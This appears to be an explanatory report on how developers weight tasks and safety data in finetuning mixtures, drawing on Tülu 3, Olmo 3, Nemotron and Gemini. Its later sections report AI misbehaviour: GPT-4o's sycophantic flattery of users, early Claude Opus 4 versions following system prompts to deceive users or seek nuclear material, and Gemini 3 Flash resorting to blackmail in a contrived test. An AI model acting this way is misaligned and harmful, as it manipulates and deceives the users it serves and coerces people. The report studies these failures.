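Developers who publish their recipes set task weights mostly by judgement. They test whether each dataset helps, combine the useful ones, compare a few mixtures and try out the best models by hand. The leading closed laboratories keep their task weights secret, but two of them have described models that behaved badly after part of the training lost influence or was missing.

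### The mixtures behind Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI has published the fullest accounts. The table groups the dataset counts for three of its models and gives them as shares of the SFT examples. Lambert and colleagues report the counts for Tülu 3. Ettinger and colleagues report them for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, and for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly.

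| Task | Tülu 3 (2024) | Olmo 3 Think (2025) | Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 12.4% | 3.7% | 14.4% |
| Precise instructions | 3.2% | 15.8% | 6.4% |
| Mathematics | 35.6% | 38.0% | 12.5% |
| Science | 1.1% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Code | 15.1% | 29.7% | 15.3% |
| Safety | 11.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Languages other than English | 10.6% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| Logic and other checkable reasoning | none | none | 21.9% |
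| Tool use | none | none | 10.6% |
| Other | 10.1% | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| Total examples | 939,000 | 2,254,000 | 2,152,000 |

A task's weight can fall without anyone deciding to lower it if the rest of the mixture grows. Between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, safety's share fell by more than half, while the rest of the mixture grew to about two and a half times its size. The amount of safety data changed much less. Tülu 3 had 111,000 safety examples, Olmo 3 Think had 86,000 and Olmo 3 Instruct had 110,000, all from the same three collections.

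Measuring by share of examples also overstates the weight of safety data, which made up only 4.7% of the Tülu 3 tokens by Li, Liu and Xing's count.

Lambert and colleagues started with the skills on which their previous mixture, Tülu 2, lagged behind other models. For each skill, they ignored the others and looked for the data that produced the best specialist model, to estimate how good a combined model could become. They then merged these datasets into one mixture and kept revising it. Removing examples that overlapped with the tests lowered scores slightly.

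Many of the final shares come from round-number limits on individual datasets. Lambert and colleagues took 50,000 examples from a mathematics collection of 22 million, and 100,000 of the 241,000 in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They also repeated 24 prompts with handwritten answers ten times each. This amounts to capped sampling with a different cap for every dataset.

When Lambert and colleagues removed the safety data from the finished mixture, the safety score fell by 18 points. The other eleven benchmarks hardly changed, averaging 57.1 with the safety data and 56.5 without it. They conclude that safety data is "generally orthogonal" to the rest. There was a small trade-off with chat, however, since removing WildChat raised the safety score from 93.1 to 95.2 but lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, from 12.4 to 7.5.

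Removing a whole dataset tests only a weight of zero, so it doesn't show whether Tülu 3 would have been better with half or twice as much safety data.

### How the Olmo 3 team tested its mixtures

Ettinger and colleagues added datasets instead of removing them. They trained one model on a base mixture of 100,000 examples, then trained other models, each on that mixture plus up to 100,000 examples from one category. Almost every dataset helped on at least one benchmark, so the final mixture included some of each.

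Adding safety data raised the average score from 39.2 to 40.9 in the tests for Olmo 3 Think, but lowered it from 29.0 to 27.0 in the tests for Olmo 3 Instruct, the worst result of the eight categories. In the Instruct tests, the score on a set of coding problems fell from 23.2 to 14.0. Adding data on precise instructions lowered that score almost as much, so the drop in coding may have little to do with safety.

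These experiments are a poor guide to how much safety data to use. They added about 100,000 safety examples to a base of 100,000, so safety made up roughly half of the training data, about ten times its share in the final mixtures. The published comparison also omits the safety benchmark, so it shows only how safety data affected other skills.

The tests for DPO came closer to a search over weights. Ettinger and colleagues fixed the data budget, because more preference data did not always give a better model. Their baseline was 100,000 examples drawn almost uniformly from the pool, with WildChat limited to 35%. They then trained models on half baseline data and half data from one domain. Giving a domain a larger share did not always improve its scores, and extra code prompts lowered the scores on code. Using these results and what they call "expert intuition", they designed nine mixtures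 by hand, tested them and kept the best. The hand-made mixtures beat the nearly uniform baseline.

For Olmo 3 Think, such tests take more computation because the answers contain long reasoning, so the team compared only the three best DPO mixtures from the Instruct experiments. For reinforcement learning, they trained on each dataset separately for 500 to 1,000 steps, then chose roughly equal amounts from each domain. Precise instructions and mathematics each made up 29% of the prompts, code 22% and general chat 20%. They chose this mixture for the 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the larger one to save time and computation.

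To make the final choice, the Olmo 3 team trained models with several learning rates, picked the best candidates by benchmark score, then informally judged their answers to a set of questions in what they call a "vibe test". For Olmo 3 Instruct, they carried two DPO models forward into reinforcement learning, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but gave better answers in the vibe test. They also considered answer length, since some benchmarks reward longer answers.

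The safety scores of the finished models don't follow the safety shares closely. The table shows the score after each stage of training.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (longer reinforcement learning) | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 |

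After SFT, the Think model scored 27 points lower than the Instruct model, although safety data made up similar shares of their training mixes (3.8% for Think and 5.1% for Instruct). One possible reason is that DeepSeek-R1 wrote Think's safety answers, while other models wrote Instruct's. Instruct also started from the Think model, so it went through two rounds of SFT.

Later stages can matter as much as the SFT mixture. In both Tülu 3 models, DPO and reinforcement learning cost 6 to 8 points of safety. In Olmo 3 Think, extending reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps raised the score by 15 points, even though none of the datasets in that stage was labelled as safety data. (Some of the chat prompts came from the Tülu 3 mixture and may have concerned safety.)

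### Weights in recent reports

Developers often reuse an existing mixture instead of searching for a new one. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a model that has a different architecture from Olmo 3 but uses the same Instruct data for SFT and DPO. For the Think version, the team only added examples of tool use, repeating them three times so that they would make up a larger share of the tokens.

NVIDIA publishes the exact task weights for one training stage of its newest open model. In this stage, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), several specialist models act as teachers for a single student. The weights are the shares of prompts that go to each teacher. The student writes an answer to each prompt, and the teacher for that kind of task scores every token. Training raises the probability of tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does.

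| Teacher | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic tasks (such as software engineering and search) | 35% | none |
| Reasoning | 25% | none |
| Alignment (chat and human preferences) | 20% | 30% |
| Using image tools | 15% | 20% |
| Reasoning about images | none | 20% |
| Reasoning about video and tracking objects | none | 20% |
| Frozen copy of the student | 5% | 10% |

NVIDIA changed the shares because benchmark scores improved at different speeds. Some peaked within a few steps and then declined, which is the problem mSFT addresses in supervised finetuning. The first stage therefore favours skills that improve quickly, and the second favours chat and vision, which improve more slowly.

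NVIDIA keeps the agentic and reasoning prompts in the second stage. On these prompts, it trains the student to match a frozen copy of itself from the end of the first stage. This has no effect while the student still answers as it did before, but if its answers start to change, training moves them back toward the copy's. This keeps a small positive weight on the old skills.

The best number of passes over a dataset can depend on which model generated the answers. For an earlier Nemotron model, DeepSeek V4 Pro had generated most of the reasoning examples, and performance levelled off after about one pass. When NVIDIA used Kimi K3 to generate new answers to the same problems, performance kept improving over several passes. NVIDIA suspects that a smaller model takes longer to learn from Kimi K3's more concise reasoning.

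The same report describes the kinds of safety data in the SFT mixture but doesn't give their share. Its predecessor, *Nemotron 3 Super*, explains how NVIDIA wrote such data. A classifier assigns each prompt a type of response, such as a refusal with a brief explanation, a helpline number, or help with only the harmless part of the request. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning on 21 kinds of task at once, including one to reduce over-refusal and one to teach the model to resist attempts to get around its safety training. When NVIDIA trained on one kind of task alone, performance on other benchmarks fell severely.

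Small developers work by trial and error too. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a Brazilian-Portuguese model that needed three rounds of safety finetuning to reach an acceptable balance. The developers compared the rounds using only 16 harmful prompts and 34 harmless ones, so a single answer moved the safety score by 6 points. The results suggested that the share of general data mattered more than the amount of any one component, though the developers note that this clue came from trial and error rather than a controlled experiment.

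### What the closed laboratories don't disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish which datasets they finetune on, what share each dataset receives or how they weight the reward signals in reinforcement learning. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's description of Claude 4's training data as a "proprietary mix". The report lists the sources, including public web pages, paid contractors and users who opted in, but not their proportions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that how reward signals are weighted shapes a model's behaviour, but doesn't give the weights.

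Microsoft AI (2026) calls balancing safety and helpfulness a key technical challenge in developing its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. The company trained for both during reinforcement learning and measured progress with internal safety benchmarks, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements.

### How much of Gemini's behaviour comes from SFT?

An experiment from 2026 gives some idea of how much the SFT mixture matters in a leading closed model. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and finetuned them on Gemini's SFT mixture, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. They compared these models with the production versions, which had gone through every stage, on four groups of tests:

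- single prompts that pose an alignment dilemma, where another model judged whether Gemini chose wrongly and whether it seemed to know that it was being tested
- harmful prompts, and harmless ones that look harmful, to measure unsafe answers and over-refusal
- a programming task in which the model could cheat instead of making its code faster
- 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users, checked automatically for several kinds of bad behaviour

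The SFT-only models scored about the same as the production models throughout. The team had not expected this, and concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together. They plan to focus more of their safety work on SFT.

They also warn against extending the result to other model families or future versions of Gemini. Olmo 3 Think shows why, since its safety score rose by 15 points with longer reinforcement learning alone. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining, because every model in the comparison had both. And reinforcement learning could still have an indirect influence if models already trained with it wrote some of the SFT answers.

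### Why deleting examples may not delete a behaviour

If SFT causes an unwanted behaviour, the obvious remedy is to delete the examples that display it. In a follow-up from June 2026, Google DeepMind's researchers report that this often works surprisingly poorly. They considered several explanations:

- The filter misses mild examples, and the model generalises from them to stronger forms.
- Training on another model's answers passes on its traits even when the answers seem unrelated to them, an effect known as subliminal learning.
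- The model infers what kind of assistant would have written the remaining answers, and that assistant also has the unwanted trait.
- The prompts are unusual, or they leave open how the model should behave in the test, so it falls back on habits from pretraining.
- Pretraining has fixed the trait so firmly that no SFT data would remove it.

To choose between these, they studied three behaviours of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed negative emotion when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026 when summarising recent documents, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

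Researchers took 10,000 random prompts from the Olmo 3 SFT data and finetuned the pretrained Flash model on them several times, changing only the answers. One set of answers came from the original data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another. Blackmail and confusion about the date persisted with Gemini's answers but not with the others, so pretraining had not made those traits inevitable, and the Olmo prompts alone did not cause them. Negative emotion declined whichever model wrote the answers, which suggests that negative emotion depends on something specific to Gemini's own SFT prompts.

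The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. An automatic grader found 734 prompts (7%) where at least one answer mentioned a date, and 540 (5%) where at least one involved role-play. They used the date examples to study date confusion and the role-play examples to study blackmail.

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Did the behaviour appear? |
|---|---|---|
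| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No, or much less |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Yes, almost as much as before |

Replacing the answers on a small set of prompts largely removed the behaviour, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. The researchers describe this as adjacent behaviour filling the gap left by the deleted prompts. They don't know whether it comes from milder examples elsewhere in the data or from an inference about what kind of assistant the model should be.

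Deleting the visible examples sets their weight to zero. The model no longer learns the behaviour from them, but nothing in the data teaches it an alternative. The remaining answers come from the same teacher and can still push the model towards the same behaviour. Replacing the answers instead gives a positive weight to the behaviour the developer wants.

Blackmail was especially hard to trace to one source because almost every replacement the researchers tried changed how often it occurred. It increased even when they used Gemini's answers for only 89 prompts (0.9% of the data). These prompts came from a safety dataset and were chosen because at least one model had refused them. A small nominal weight therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect.

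These results are preliminary. The blackmail scores were noisy, and the SFT-only Olmo model used for comparison may have avoided blackmail just because it rarely noticed the opportunity. The researchers also chose most of the prompt groups by guesswork, and they have not yet replaced answers in Gemini's own SFT data.

### A new reward signal in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and started to reverse it three days later.

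The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen even if nobody changes the weight of the main signal. Suppose that weight is 1, and a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main signal. If the developer adds user ratings with a weight of 0.25, and users rate the flattering answer 1 point higher, its combined score is now higher than the honest answer's by −0.2 + 0.25 = 0.05. Training now rewards flattery, although the main signal still has four times the weight of the user ratings.

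OpenAI established that the model had changed and that going back to the earlier version ended the problem, but it describes its explanation as an "early assessment". It does not report comparing models trained with and without the new ratings signal, so it remains uncertain how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

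Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model also did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. No test before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied more on the positive results and released it. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and decided that problems with a model's general behaviour can block a release.

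### A missing dataset in Claude Opus 4

In tests before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic found that early versions would follow clearly harmful instructions in the system prompt. In the role of a shopping assistant for illegal markets, the model tried to find weapons-grade nuclear material. In another test, system prompts instructed the model to deceive users, for instance by selling them sham medical products, and the early versions complied almost every time.

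Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only finetuning dataset with harmful system prompts. The model had presumably learned to refuse harmful requests from users, but it had no examples of refusing when the system prompt was harmful. Jan and colleagues found a similar gap when their safety data consisted mostly of text requests.

Fortune (2025) reported that restoring the dataset largely solved the problem. But according to the system card, Anthropic did not think the omission was the sole cause, and it needed several changes to its finetuning methods to correct the behaviour. The final model very rarely complied in such cases. Anthropic does not describe a version in which it only restored the dataset, so nobody outside the company can say how much the omission mattered.

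The system card also describes a problem caused by too much data of one kind. About 150,000 published transcripts from an earlier Anthropic experiment had ended up in the pretraining data, without the system prompts that explained their fictional setting. An early version of the model sometimes reproduced details from that fiction, such as an invented chicken company. By then it was too late to remove the transcripts from pretraining, so Anthropic finetuned the model on the same prompts, with answers based on the behaviour of an older model that had never been trained on the transcripts. This fixed most but not all of the problem.
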